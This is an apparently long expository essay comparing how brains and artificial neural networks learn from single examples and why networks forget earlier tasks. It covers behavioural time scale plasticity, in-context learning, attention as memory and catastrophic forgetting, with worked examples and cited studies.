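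The learning rule may also be part of the explanation. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains resemble extremely large networks trained with very high learning rates on small, varied datasets. This would remove the small-step problem, but it is still a hypothesis. In simulations by Song and colleagues, predictive coding learned faster than backpropagation from few examples, which suggests that a different rule can help, at least in small networks.

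Language models are also trained on a different task from the one children face. In an older LessWrong thread, *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency*, one respondent argued that predicting the next token is the wrong problem, and that models learn to talk sensibly only as a side effect. Another comment pointed out that children can ask questions and be corrected, while a model in its main training gets whatever text comes next. A learner who can choose examples that distinguish between the remaining possibilities may need far fewer examples than one who has to wait for useful ones to turn up.

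## How brains and networks learn from one example

A brain that learned only in small steps would struggle to remember something that happened once. The hippocampus has a faster form of plasticity, in which a single event can strengthen synapses enough to change what a neuron responds to. Artificial networks can also learn from one example, usually by storing it and comparing new inputs with it rather than by changing their weights.

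### Plasticity over seconds in the hippocampus

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes how Jeffrey Magee's team, recording from rodents running on a track in 2014, found that cells began to fire at a location after their dendrites had produced a single plateau potential there. Plateau potentials are long rises in voltage, much like the calcium spikes in cortical apical dendrites. Hebb's rule alone would require several visits to a location before a cell acquired a place field there.

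In 2017 the team reported recordings from 27 neurons in CA1, an area of the hippocampus, as mice ran laps on a treadmill. All of them had been silent for at least five minutes. Seven then produced plateaus naturally, and the researchers triggered plateaus in the other 20. The neurons acquired place fields after plateaus on an average of 1.4 laps when the plateaus occurred naturally and 5.1 laps when they were triggered. On later laps, a neuron's voltage began to rise about 3.8 seconds before the mouse reached the place where the plateau had occurred. The neuron had hardly fired on that stretch of track while the place field was forming, so the plateau must have strengthened synapses that had been active seconds before it.

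If synapses can change for several seconds around a plateau, a faster mouse covers more track in that time and should end up with a wider place field. The field widened by about 25 centimetres for each extra 10 centimetres per second of running speed. With a window of 50 milliseconds, it would have widened by half a centimetre.

The team also tested synapses directly in slices of hippocampus. They stimulated the incoming fibres, triggered a 300-millisecond plateau, and repeated the pairing five times. When the two coincided, the synapses became about three times as strong. When the input came 0.75 seconds before the plateau, they became about twice as strong, and some effect remained with gaps of nearly four seconds. Synapses also strengthened when the input came up to about two seconds after the plateau.

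Magee named the process behavioural time scale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP. One likely mechanism is a chemical version of the eligibility traces in e-prop. Each trace would last a few seconds, and a plateau would strengthen every synapse on the neuron that still had a trace. The molecular details are uncertain. The plateau is a kind of teaching signal because it determines when a neuron learns, but these experiments don't show that it carries an amount of error, as backpropagation's signal does.

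Later work found similar changes during ordinary learning. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent neurons acquired place fields in a single lap. On average, they had been active at that location on only 1.2 of the previous 22.6 laps. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (Milstein, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that the process can also reshape existing place fields. The process may not be limited to places. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, researchers used light to trigger plateau-like events in single neurons of mice learning an odour task, and the neurons then began to respond to odours.

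The neuroscientist Daniel Dombeck told Quanta Magazine that BTSP fills a long-standing gap, but his lab has found it in only some hippocampal cells. Most researchers expect BTSP to work alongside Hebbian plasticity, not replace it.

### A memory that stores each item once

To remember an event, the brain has to strengthen synapses quickly, recover the memory from an incomplete cue, and keep it separate from thousands of others. Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity*, tested whether BTSP could do the last two. Their model connects 25,000 input neurons at random to 39,000 memory neurons, about a tenth of the numbers in the corresponding areas of a rat's hippocampus. Each connection is either weak (0) or strong (1).

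Every memory item is a pattern in which about 125 input neurons are active, and the network sees it once. At that moment, each memory neuron has a 0.5% chance of being within ten seconds' reach of a plateau. This figure comes from recordings in which a CA1 neuron produced about 0.0005 plateaus a second. If a plateau is close enough, the synapses from active inputs can change:

Δw = +1 if w = 0

Δw = −1 if w = 1

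In the experimental data, weak synapses strengthen when their input arrives close in time to the plateau potential, and strong ones weaken when it arrives a few seconds further away. The model replaces this exact timing with chance, applying the rule with a probability of one half.

The rule makes recall possible because a plateau leaves a neuron with a much larger response to that item. Suppose 75 of the active inputs connect to a memory neuron and 15 of those connections are strong, so the neuron's summed input is 15. If a plateau occurs and the rule applies, the 60 weak connections become strong and the 15 strong ones become weak, which raises the sum to 60. If a third of the item is missing later, the sum is still about 40. A neuron with a firing threshold of 30 would still fire in response to the incomplete item, while one that had no plateau would not.

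In a simulation with 30,000 items, the input sums fell into two separate clusters, and recall worked well with up to a third of the cue missing. A network with fixed random connections tolerated hardly any missing input. A Hopfield network performed about as well as the model, but it needed finely graded weights, while the model's weights had only two values. Wu and Maass calculated that a version with as many input neurons as the human brain has in this area could hold 800,000 items.

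This is good evidence that a simple one-shot rule can support a large memory, though Wu and Maass chose the firing threshold to give the best recall from partial cues. The model also recognises damaged copies of stored patterns, but recognising a face from a new angle is harder because the input neurons would already have to respond similarly to both views. BTSP can therefore avoid the problem of small steps, but the learner still needs a prior to decide what an example has in common with later ones.

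### Rapid plasticity in the cortex

Two preprints from November 2025 report a similar process in the visual cortex of mice. In *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, a single plateau could cause a lasting change in how layer 5 neurons in V1 responded to images. In brain slices, a few pairings of an input with a plateau changed specific synapses, even when the two were seconds apart.

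The other preprint, *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity*, studied a higher visual area while mice learned a task. When a new image began to bring a reward, some neurons abruptly changed which images they responded to. Plateaus changed a neuron's output over many seconds, in some cases from one trial to the next, but bursts of rapid firing did not. When the researchers inhibited the outer dendrites, where plateaus begin, the population of neurons adapted more slowly. This result links plateaus to learning more directly than the V1 experiment does, though inhibiting a dendrite can also change a neuron's activity in other ways.

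The evidence for BTSP is still new. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* lists whether it operates in the neocortex as an open question, and in April 2026 Quanta described only "some evidence" for it there. The brain may also have other fast learning rules. According to *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, a few spikes can strengthen synapses from the cortex onto the striatum, an area involved in learning actions.

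### Recognising an image after one clear look

People can learn from one example in perception too. A Mooney image is a photograph reduced to black and white patches, and most people can't tell what it shows, even after several attempts. Once they have seen the original photograph, they recognise the Mooney image easily. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* notes that the effect can last for months or even a lifetime.

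In a study published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, a team at NYU Langone led by Biyu He and Eric Oermann looked for where the brain accesses what it learned from the photograph. The researchers first changed the images to find out what kind of information people had stored. Changing an image's size did not affect the learning, but rotating or moving it reduced the benefit somewhat. This suggests that people stored a visual pattern rather than an abstract idea such as a breed of dog, because the idea would be equally useful at any angle.

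The team then used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, to look for brain areas whose activity had the same properties. Only the high-level visual cortex matched. Recordings from electrodes already implanted in patients' brains for neurosurgical treatment showed that this area was also the first to change its activity when people used what they had learned to recognise an object.

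Finally, the team built a vision transformer with a separate module that used information accumulated from earlier images to interpret new ones. After training on enough images, it matched people's one-shot learning on this task and did better than leading models without such a module. The result supports the idea that a store of visual patterns is useful, but other designs might work equally well. The model also had long training, so it did not learn from one image alone.

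The participants already knew what dogs looked like, and the photograph showed them how to interpret one set of patches. Learning an entirely new category is harder. The study also does not show which synapses changed, because fMRI measures activity.

It is unclear whether the hippocampus takes part in this learning. *Single-neuron encoding of rapidly learned visual information reshapes human perception* reports that neurons in both the visual cortex and the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, changed their activity as people learned to recognise degraded images. In the Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *How One Glimpse Changes Our Neurons and What We See*, Marcelo Armendariz suggests that the neocortex may recognise these images through its own back-and-forth processing, without help from memory structures. If so, a fast learning rule within the cortex would be even more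 important.

### Comparing a new item with stored examples

The simplest way for a network to learn a category from one example is to store the example and compare later inputs with it. Comparing pixels directly works badly because moving a drawing slightly changes many of them. The network therefore converts each image into a shorter list of numbers, its position in a feature space. In a good feature space, two drawings of the same character lie close together even if their pixels differ.

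Suppose the stored example of character A lies at (1, 0), the example of character B lies at (0, 2), and a new drawing lands at (0.8, 0.5). Its squared distance is 0.29 from A and 2.89 from B. A prototypical network, one of the designs tried on Omniglot, turns these distances into probabilities:

P(A) = e^(−0.29) / (e^(−0.29) + e^(−2.89)) ≈ 0.93

If the network has several examples of a character, it averages their positions first. Adding another character takes one forward pass and doesn't change any weights.

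The network first learns slowly, by practising on thousands of small tasks, each with a few examples of a few characters. Backpropagation adjusts the weights so that the network places drawings of the same character closer together and drawings of different characters further apart. The weights come to encode a prior about which differences matter. This prior can also be a handicap. If the network learned to ignore colour during training, it could not learn a colour word like "chromium" from one example, because it would represent a brown tray and a green one identically.

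### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning is training on many tasks to become better at learning new ones. It has a slow outer loop that runs across tasks and a fast inner loop that runs within each task.

In one version, both loops change the weights. For example, each task in a family might require a single weight to reach a certain value, 4 in half of the tasks and 6 in the other half. One inner step, using one example, closes 40% of the gap. Starting from 0, the weight ends up 2.4 or 3.6 short. The outer loop measures the error after that step and gradually moves the starting value to 5, from which the same step leaves an error of only 0.6. The inner loop still uses ordinary gradient descent, but it now starts close to the values that tasks are likely to require.

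In another version, only the outer loop changes the weights. In 2017 Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks that received their own last choice and the resulting reward as input. After practising on many pairs of slot machines with different odds, such a network could learn which of two new machines paid better while its weights stayed fixed, because its changing activity stored what had happened so far. Backpropagation had trained a network whose activity carried out a second, faster learning process.

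Activity fades or gets overwritten, so some networks also have an external memory, a table where they can write and look up entries. Adam Santoro and colleagues tested one on Omniglot in 2016. They assigned labels to characters at random in every new task, so the network could not store the right label for a character in its weights. It had to learn a general procedure for writing a character's features and label into the table and finding that entry when a similar character appeared. It could then label a character's second drawing after seeing only the first.

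### Attention as memory retrieval

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a built-in way to look things up. For each token in its context (the text it is processing), an attention layer computes a key, which the layer uses to find the token, and a value, which it returns if it does. The token now looking for information has a query. If q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key, the layer gives each token the weight

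aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

and returns the sum of aᵢvᵢ over all tokens. For all queries at once, this is usually written as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose token A has the key (1, 1, 1, 1), token B has the key (1, 1, −1, −1), and the query is (4, 0, 4, 0). The query's dot products with the two keys are 8 and 0. Dividing them by √4 gives 4 and 0, which softmax converts to weights of 98% and 2%. If each token's value is its label, the layer returns almost exactly A's label.

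The same calculation can complete a pattern. If each value is a copy of its key, the layer returns (1, 1, 0.96, 0.96), which is close to A's full pattern even though two of the query's entries were blank. Recovering a stored pattern from part of it is what a Hopfield network does. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the link is exact for a modern version of that network, whose energy is

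E = ½|q|² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β q·kᵢ)

The slope of this energy with respect to q is q − Σ aᵢkᵢ, where the attention weights aᵢ use β in place of 1/√d. The slope is zero when q equals the weighted sum of the stored patterns, and replacing q with that sum is one step of attention. Attention is therefore a form of associative memory, but it stores each item separately, whereas thousands of items share the same synapses in Wu and Maass's model.

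### In-context learning

A trained language model can use this kind of lookup to learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Suppose the input is "wug 7 dax 3 wug". In one layer, attention gives each token information about the token before it, so the representation of the 7 now includes the fact that it follows "wug". In a later layer, attention from the final "wug" uses that information to locate the 7, and the model predicts that 7 comes next. Researchers call attention units that do this induction heads.

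Language models can learn to use a single example without specially designed training tasks. Ordinary text often introduces a name or word and then repeats it, so a model that can use the first occurrence will predict later ones better. In that sense, predicting text is a form of meta-learning, with each document as a small task. The ability is more useful for rare names and words, because the model has had little chance to learn them in its weights.

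In-context learning and fine-tuning can produce quite different results from the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of new statements or put the statements in its context, then asked it the same questions.

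One set came from earlier work on the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail when asked about B. Each statement gave the name of a fictional celebrity followed by a description, and the test gave the description and offered four names. With the statements in context, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, although guessing would have given 25%. It tended to choose names that had come after descriptions in training, whatever the question was. Training on the original order had taught it to predict a description from a name, but not to predict that name from the description.

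Results on the other tests were more mixed. In-context learning had a smaller advantage for comparisons between invented words, perhaps because unfamiliar words are harder to keep track of in a long input. Fine-tuned models could reverse some facts when they belonged to a larger set of connected facts. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some questions. In a test with an invented mathematical procedure, in-context learning was better with few examples, but only fine-tuning improved much with more.

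Lampinen and colleagues also combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They put the statements in the model's context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then fine-tuned it on both the statements and what it had written. The fine-tuned model improved on nearly all the tests and often did better than in-context learning. So weights can hold information in a flexible form if its consequences are worked out first and added to the training data.

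### The case for episodic memory

Someone who writes out the consequences of a fact has to guess which ones will matter. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that it is often better to keep the original experience and work out its consequences later. The title refers to rat experiments that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place, which showed that they had learned where the food and water were before they needed them.

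The problem for language models is easiest to see with a fact that a model has met in only one order:

| Question | Fact in context | Fact only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Usually right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The researchers trained small transformers on several tasks of this kind. In one, the model learned 4,096 codebooks, each a list of symbols and their replacements. For a given codebook, some symbols never appeared in the practice messages. The model could encode messages containing those symbols if the codebook was in its context. Without the codebook in context, it almost always failed, even though it could recite the whole codebook.

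The researchers then gave the model a simple episodic memory, which placed past training documents in its context. At least one was relevant, and the rest were usually distractors. With this memory, the model encoded the difficult messages and reversed the facts very well. In a maze task based on the rat experiments, the memory also helped agents reach objects that had never been their goal, though the agents still failed often. Adding irrelevant documents did not help much, so the benefit came from the content of the memories.

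This result is limited in two ways. The experimenters selected the relevant document, so the model did not have to find the right memory among thousands, which is itself a hard problem. The model also had to learn how to use a memory. When the training data contained no documents that showed a fact in both directions, accuracy on reversed facts was only about 12%, even when the model was given the relevant document.

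Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus plays a similar role in animals. Damage to it impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others, so latent learning probably doesn't always depend on it. The usual explanation for the division of labour between hippocampus and cortex is that a separate fast memory protects older knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues add that the brain could also use a stored episode to answer questions that had not come up when it happened.

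### How far in-context learning answers the objection

A language model trained by backpropagation can read a new word once and use it correctly in the next sentence. This is an example of in-context learning, which is strong evidence that such networks can learn from one example, at least well enough for many practical purposes. The model acquires this ability through small gradient steps during training but doesn't need them to use it.

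The reply is incomplete as a comparison with the brain because the conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The model loses the new word when its context ends, unless something stores the text and supplies it again. By contrast, five pairings with a plateau in Magee's slices strengthened synapses for as long as the team recorded, and people can still recognise a Mooney image months after one look at the photograph. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it again requires many or varied examples.

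A language model with saved notes can remember for as long as the notes last. Whether the model itself has learned depends on whether the notes count as part of it. They seem a reasonable counterpart to the hippocampus, which is also separate from the cortex. But attention looks up exact copies of earlier text, while a brain has to rebuild a memory from synapses that also store other memories. In-context learning also depends on all the text a model was trained on, so it does not explain how a child learns from so much less.

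## Why learning tasks in sequence erases earlier ones

A neural network learns something new by changing weights that already produce its earlier answers. If it trains only on the new material, it can lose an old skill completely, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. It became an objection to neural networks as models of the brain because people seem to learn one thing after another without such losses. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), for example, states that healthy people "hardly suffer" from catastrophic forgetting.

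### How learning one item changes another answer

Suppose a network has learned item A and now takes one small gradient step on item B. Let a be the gradient of the loss on A, and b the gradient of the loss on B. The step changes the weights by −ηb, so to a first approximation the loss on A changes by

ΔL ≈ −η (a · b)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When the sum is positive, the step on B also improves the answer to A, and when it is negative, the step makes that answer worse.

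A single linear neuron with two inputs is enough to show how learning a second task can worsen performance on the first. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error. In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the target is 1. Only the first weight affects the output, so training takes the weights to (1, 0). In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the target is 0. The neuron outputs 1 at first, and each training step lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

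Weights of (1, −1) would have satisfied both tasks. But the loss on B is zero wherever the two weights cancel out, and gradient descent went to the nearest such point. Training on B used no information about A that could have led it elsewhere.

The formula predicts no rise in the loss on A from the first step on B, because A's answer is still perfect and its gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step takes the weights to (0.9, −0.1). A's gradient is then (−0.1, 0) and B's is (0.8, 0.8), so their dot product is −0.08 and the next step should raise the loss on A by 0.008. The actual rise is 0.0112, because the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss.

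If training alternates between A and B, with the neuron relearning each task before switching, its output for A after each round on B is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. The weights therefore approach a solution to both tasks, which training on each task once doesn't reach. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the hippocampus provides this kind of mixed practice for the cortex.

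### Overlap causes both interference and transfer

For a linear neuron, each gradient is the error multiplied by the input, so the dot product of two gradients is the product of the two errors times the dot product of the two inputs. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of zero, so training on one can't affect the answer to the other.

Overlap also allows earlier learning to help with a new task, which is called transfer. Suppose B's target is 2 instead of 0. An untrained neuron would output 0, an error of 2, while one that has learned A would output 1, an error of 1. But learning B changes the weights to (1.5, 0.5), which raises the output for A to 1.5. If no two tasks overlapped, a system would avoid interference but would have to learn every task from scratch.

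In a deeper network, the same calculation applies to each layer, with the activity entering the layer in place of the input. Two tasks with completely different inputs can therefore still interfere if they activate the same hidden neurons. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews a decade of attempts to reduce this overlap. Activating fewer hidden neurons at once reduced forgetting, but it also made the networks worse at generalising to new examples.

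### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen trained a standard backpropagation network on the 17 "ones" addition facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had learned them thoroughly, they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, such as 2 + 7 and 7 + 2. As French reports, the share of ones facts it got right fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos. After five more trials it was 1%, and after 15 trials it was zero.

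The two sets of facts don't contradict each other, so a single set of weights could have produced all the right answers. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden neurons and the learning rate, and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

They also imitated a 1959 experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the original pairs fairly gradually as they learned the new ones, but the network again forgot catastrophically.

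Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested how well networks recognize items they have seen before, mostly using encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as output. The networks were trained on items one after another, then tested. They quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More training could also make them worse at telling old items from new ones, whereas one would expect more study to make a person better. A likely reason is that a network trained to copy many patterns becomes good at copying any pattern, so new items also seem familiar.

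These experiments showed that ordinary backpropagation networks were poor models of human memory for lists. The experiments were less fair as a comparison of learning rules, because the networks started with random weights, while the people already knew thousands of words. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found in 1993, according to French, that prior training can remove the problem. They first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular set of patterns. New patterns of the same kind then resembled those it had already learned, and learning them no longer caused catastrophic interference.

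### Measuring what a network has forgotten

The early studies counted an item as forgotten if any output neuron was more than 0.5 away from its correct value. This criterion can make forgetting look more complete than it is. Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg instead measured savings, which is how much faster a network relearns old items than it learned them the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus had used the same idea to study human memory in the nineteenth century. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often recovered quickly, although later studies found cases where they did not.

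In the two-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the neuron first needs 44 steps to bring its answer to A within 0.01 of the target. After learning B, it needs 38 steps to relearn A to the same accuracy, about 14% fewer. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Lee, 2026) cites several recent studies in which a network retained knowledge after its performance had dropped sharply, including some with language models.

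Research on continual learning (learning from a sequence of tasks while keeping what was learned before) usually tests every task after each stage of training. For example, a network that learns three tasks might score as follows:

| After training on | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | | |
| B | 70% | 94% | |
| C | 60% | 80% | 93% |

Its average final accuracy is 78%. Forgetting is the best earlier score on a task minus the final score, which gives 35 percentage points for A and 14 for B. A related measure, backward transfer, is the final score minus the score just after the network learned the task. It is usually negative, but it can be positive if learning later tasks improves performance on an earlier one.

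### Whether the network knows which task it faces

The same loss of knowledge can produce very different scores, depending on what the test requires. A common benchmark splits the MNIST digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Researchers use it in three ways:

- **Task-incremental learning:** the network receives the task's identity with each image. If it knows that a digit is a 2 or a 3, it only has to choose between those two.
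- **Domain-incremental learning:** the network does not know which pair the digit comes from, but the question is the same for every pair, such as whether the digit is even or odd.
- **Class-incremental learning:** the network has to name the digit, choosing among all the digits it has seen so far.

A network that remembered only how to tell an 8 from a 9 would guess correctly half the time on the first four pairs in the task-incremental and domain-incremental versions, and score about 60% overall. In the class-incremental version, it would call every digit an 8 or a 9 and score about 20%.

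Being told which task it is doing can also help a network forget less, because it can keep separate output weights for each task. Later training can then overwrite only the shared hidden weights. Class-incremental learning is the hardest version because the network has to tell a 2 from an 8 but is never trained on both in the same stage. Training on 8s and 9s also teaches it to answer only 8 or 9.

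People are rarely told which task they are facing, but they often have good clues. Someone who has learned French and Spanish can usually tell from the surroundings which one to speak. A comparison between people and networks is fair only if both have similar clues.

### A temporary drop at the start of a new task

Networks can also forget temporarily, even when training on the old task continues. In 2023 Matthias De Lange, Gido van de Ven and Tinne Tuytelaars described the stability gap, a sharp drop in performance on old tasks just after a new one begins, followed by partial or full recovery. Researchers had mostly missed it because they tested networks only after training on each task ended.

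The two-weight example shows how it can happen. The neuron has learned A, with weights of (1, 0), and now trains on both tasks at once, with equal emphasis and a learning rate of 0.1. At first it makes no error on A, so only B's gradient moves the weights, and the answer to A starts to fall. As the error on A grows, A's gradient counteracts the fall. After eight steps, the answer to A has dropped from 1 to 0.71. It recovers to 0.94 after 50 steps and 0.99 after 100, as the weights approach (1, −1).

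Moving the weights in a straight line from (1, 0) to (1, −1) would have avoided the drop, because A's answer would have stayed at 1 the whole way. Gradient descent doesn't take that route because lowering both weights reduces the total loss faster at the start. *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (van de Ven, 2026) describes the same result in a full-sized network trained on images. A straight path without forgetting connected the old weights to the new ones, but gradient descent did not follow it.

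Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the gap in programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The programs had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The three tasks used the same physics, but each mixed the four measurements of the cart and pole differently and included a label identifying the task. When a new task began, the programs trained on it and all earlier tasks in equal proportions. The team tested them every 15 steps early in each stage and repeated the experiment 50 times with each of four learning algorithms.

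All four algorithms showed a sharp drop in performance on an earlier task after at least one switch, followed by partial or full recovery. With two of them, performance on the first task stayed high along a straight line between the weights before and after a stage, so a better route existed, as in the two-weight example. With the other two, performance also dropped along the straight line, though a different route might have avoided this.

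The stability gap matters for a system that has to work while it learns, even if the final result is good. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports a method that reduced the gap but did not improve final performance.

It also suggests a test of how brains learn. If the cortex protects old knowledge by rehearsing it during gradient-like learning, people might briefly get worse at an old task when they start a new one, even if they keep practising both. In November 2026, researchers at Groningen and Leuven argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that this kind of forgetting could help explain human learning, according to the University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026). In a talk that March, van de Ven had outlined an experiment in which people would learn one task, then practise it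 alongside a second while being tested on the first. A drop in performance on the first task would support the comparison with networks. If no drop appeared, that would suggest the brain somehow avoids the problem, though a short drop would be easy to miss.

### Losing the ability to learn

Long training on changing tasks can also make a network worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because a network could lose every old skill and still learn new ones quickly.

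Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart thousands of pairs of ImageNet photograph classes, one pair after another. It never had to remember earlier pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs still fell from as high as 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

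One cause is that some neurons stop responding. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their summed input is negative. If the weights change so that a neuron outputs zero for every input, the slope of its response is also zero, so backpropagation no longer changes its incoming weights. The team also found that the weights grew and that activity in the hidden layers became less varied. Regularly resetting a few little-used neurons kept the network able to learn.

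Earlier in 2024, Clare Lyle and colleagues had reported that several independent mechanisms contribute to loss of plasticity, and that fixing only one is often not enough. In their tests, it worked well to combine two standard techniques, one that keeps the activity in each layer within a steady range and one that continually shrinks the weights. Loss of plasticity therefore looks more like a fault in common training methods than an unavoidable result of backpropagation.

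### Blocked practice in people and networks

The formula implies that a network should do best when examples of different tasks are mixed. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, found that people can do better when they practise one task at a time.

About 200 adults decided which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. In one garden, a tree's growth depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how many branches it had. A picture of the garden showed participants which task they were doing, but they had to learn the rules from feedback. Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden. One group finished all its trials in one garden before moving to the other, a second switched every 20 trials, a third switched every two trials, and a fourth switched at random. The final test used new trees, switched gardens at random and gave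 no feedback.

The group with the longest blocks did best overall, beating the group trained with random switching by about half a standard deviation. It also did better on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had experienced only one change during training. People in the random-switching group were more likely to blend the rules, for example by letting leafiness affect their choices in the garden where only branches mattered.

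A standard deep network trained on the same images forgot the first task under blocked training, with interference mainly in its deeper layers. Teaching the network to represent the trees' leafiness and branchiness before it learned the tasks reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it. Prior knowledge also mattered for people, since those who already tended to judge the trees' similarity by these features gained most from blocked practice.

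This is good evidence that people organise a sequence of tasks differently from a simple network. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a later model that adds a slowly fading signal for the current task. When tasks switch often, the signals for the old and new tasks are active together, which could explain why people mix up the rules.

*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found that the advantage of blocked practice extends beyond trees. People in that study learned to predict what would happen next in stories that followed one of two patterns, with the location indicating which. But Flesch and colleagues cite studies of sports skills, translation and mathematics, among others, in which people did better with mixed practice. Whether people benefit from blocked practice seems to depend on the task, so they do not always differ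 from networks in this respect.

People and networks can also respond to training order in the same way. Summerfield (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, found that both tend to settle on rules too simple for the data and benefit from learning simple rules before exceptions.

### Transfer and interference on matched tasks

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues tested more directly whether people avoid catastrophic forgetting. They gave 305 people a sequence of tasks and paired each person with a small linear network that received the same items in the same order.

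The participants learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter location followed from its summer one by a fixed rule, such as moving 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials of this task (task A), the participants did 120 trials of task B, which used six new plants. The rule stayed the same for one group (Same), shifted by 30 degrees for another (Near) and shifted by 180 degrees for a third (Far). Everyone then returned to the original plants, with no feedback on the winter locations. Participants showed interference if they used the rule from task B for these plants.

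Similar rules helped people learn task B but also caused more interference. People in the Near group were about 20 percentage points more likely than those in the Far group to use the wrong rule when they returned to task A. The networks showed a more extreme version of this pattern. Those in the Near condition switched completely to the new rule, while those in the Far condition had no interference.

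In the Near condition, the networks' hidden layers represented both sets of plants along the same directions of activity, so learning the new rule overwrote the old one. In the Far condition, the hidden layers represented the new plants along directions at right angles to the old ones, which protected task A but made task B slower to learn.

In the Near group, 47.5% of people mostly used the new rule when they returned to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call them "lumpers" and the others "splitters". The researchers reproduced this difference by changing the size of the networks' starting weights. With small starting weights, a network builds its hidden activity around the rule that the plants share. With large ones, each plant already produces its own pattern of hidden activity, and learning changes those patterns relatively little.

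| | Lumpers | Splitters | Networks, small starting weights | Networks, large starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the switch to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location was never shown | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on memorised summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

An accuracy of 1 is perfect, and random answers would average 0.5. Lumpers were better at applying a rule, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants. When asked at the end which half of the experiment a plant had first appeared in, splitters were also right more often (90% of the time, compared with 76% for lumpers). So the two groups did not simply differ in how much attention they paid throughout.

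People resembled the networks less when the rule shifted by 180 degrees. The networks at first applied the old rule to almost every new plant, and their accuracy was 0.94 lower than in the Same condition, while people's was only about 0.24 lower. People may have dropped the old rule after one or two failures, which a network that learns in small steps can't do.

It is also unclear whether the lumpers had forgotten the old rule. Nobody told them there were two tasks, so they could reasonably have concluded that the planet's seasons had changed for every plant. Asking them for the original rule, or measuring how quickly they relearned it, would help determine whether they had forgotten it or just believed it no longer applied. Without brain recordings, similar errors don't show that people and networks represent the tasks in the same way.

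Another study, *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, found a similar pattern with different tasks. Both people and a neural network had trouble when two tasks were similar but not identical.

### Whether only machines forget in this way

People can also suffer this kind of forgetting. Holton and colleagues found substantial interference in people. Earlier, *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reported that learning a second movement task wiped out the benefits of learning the first under some conditions but not others.

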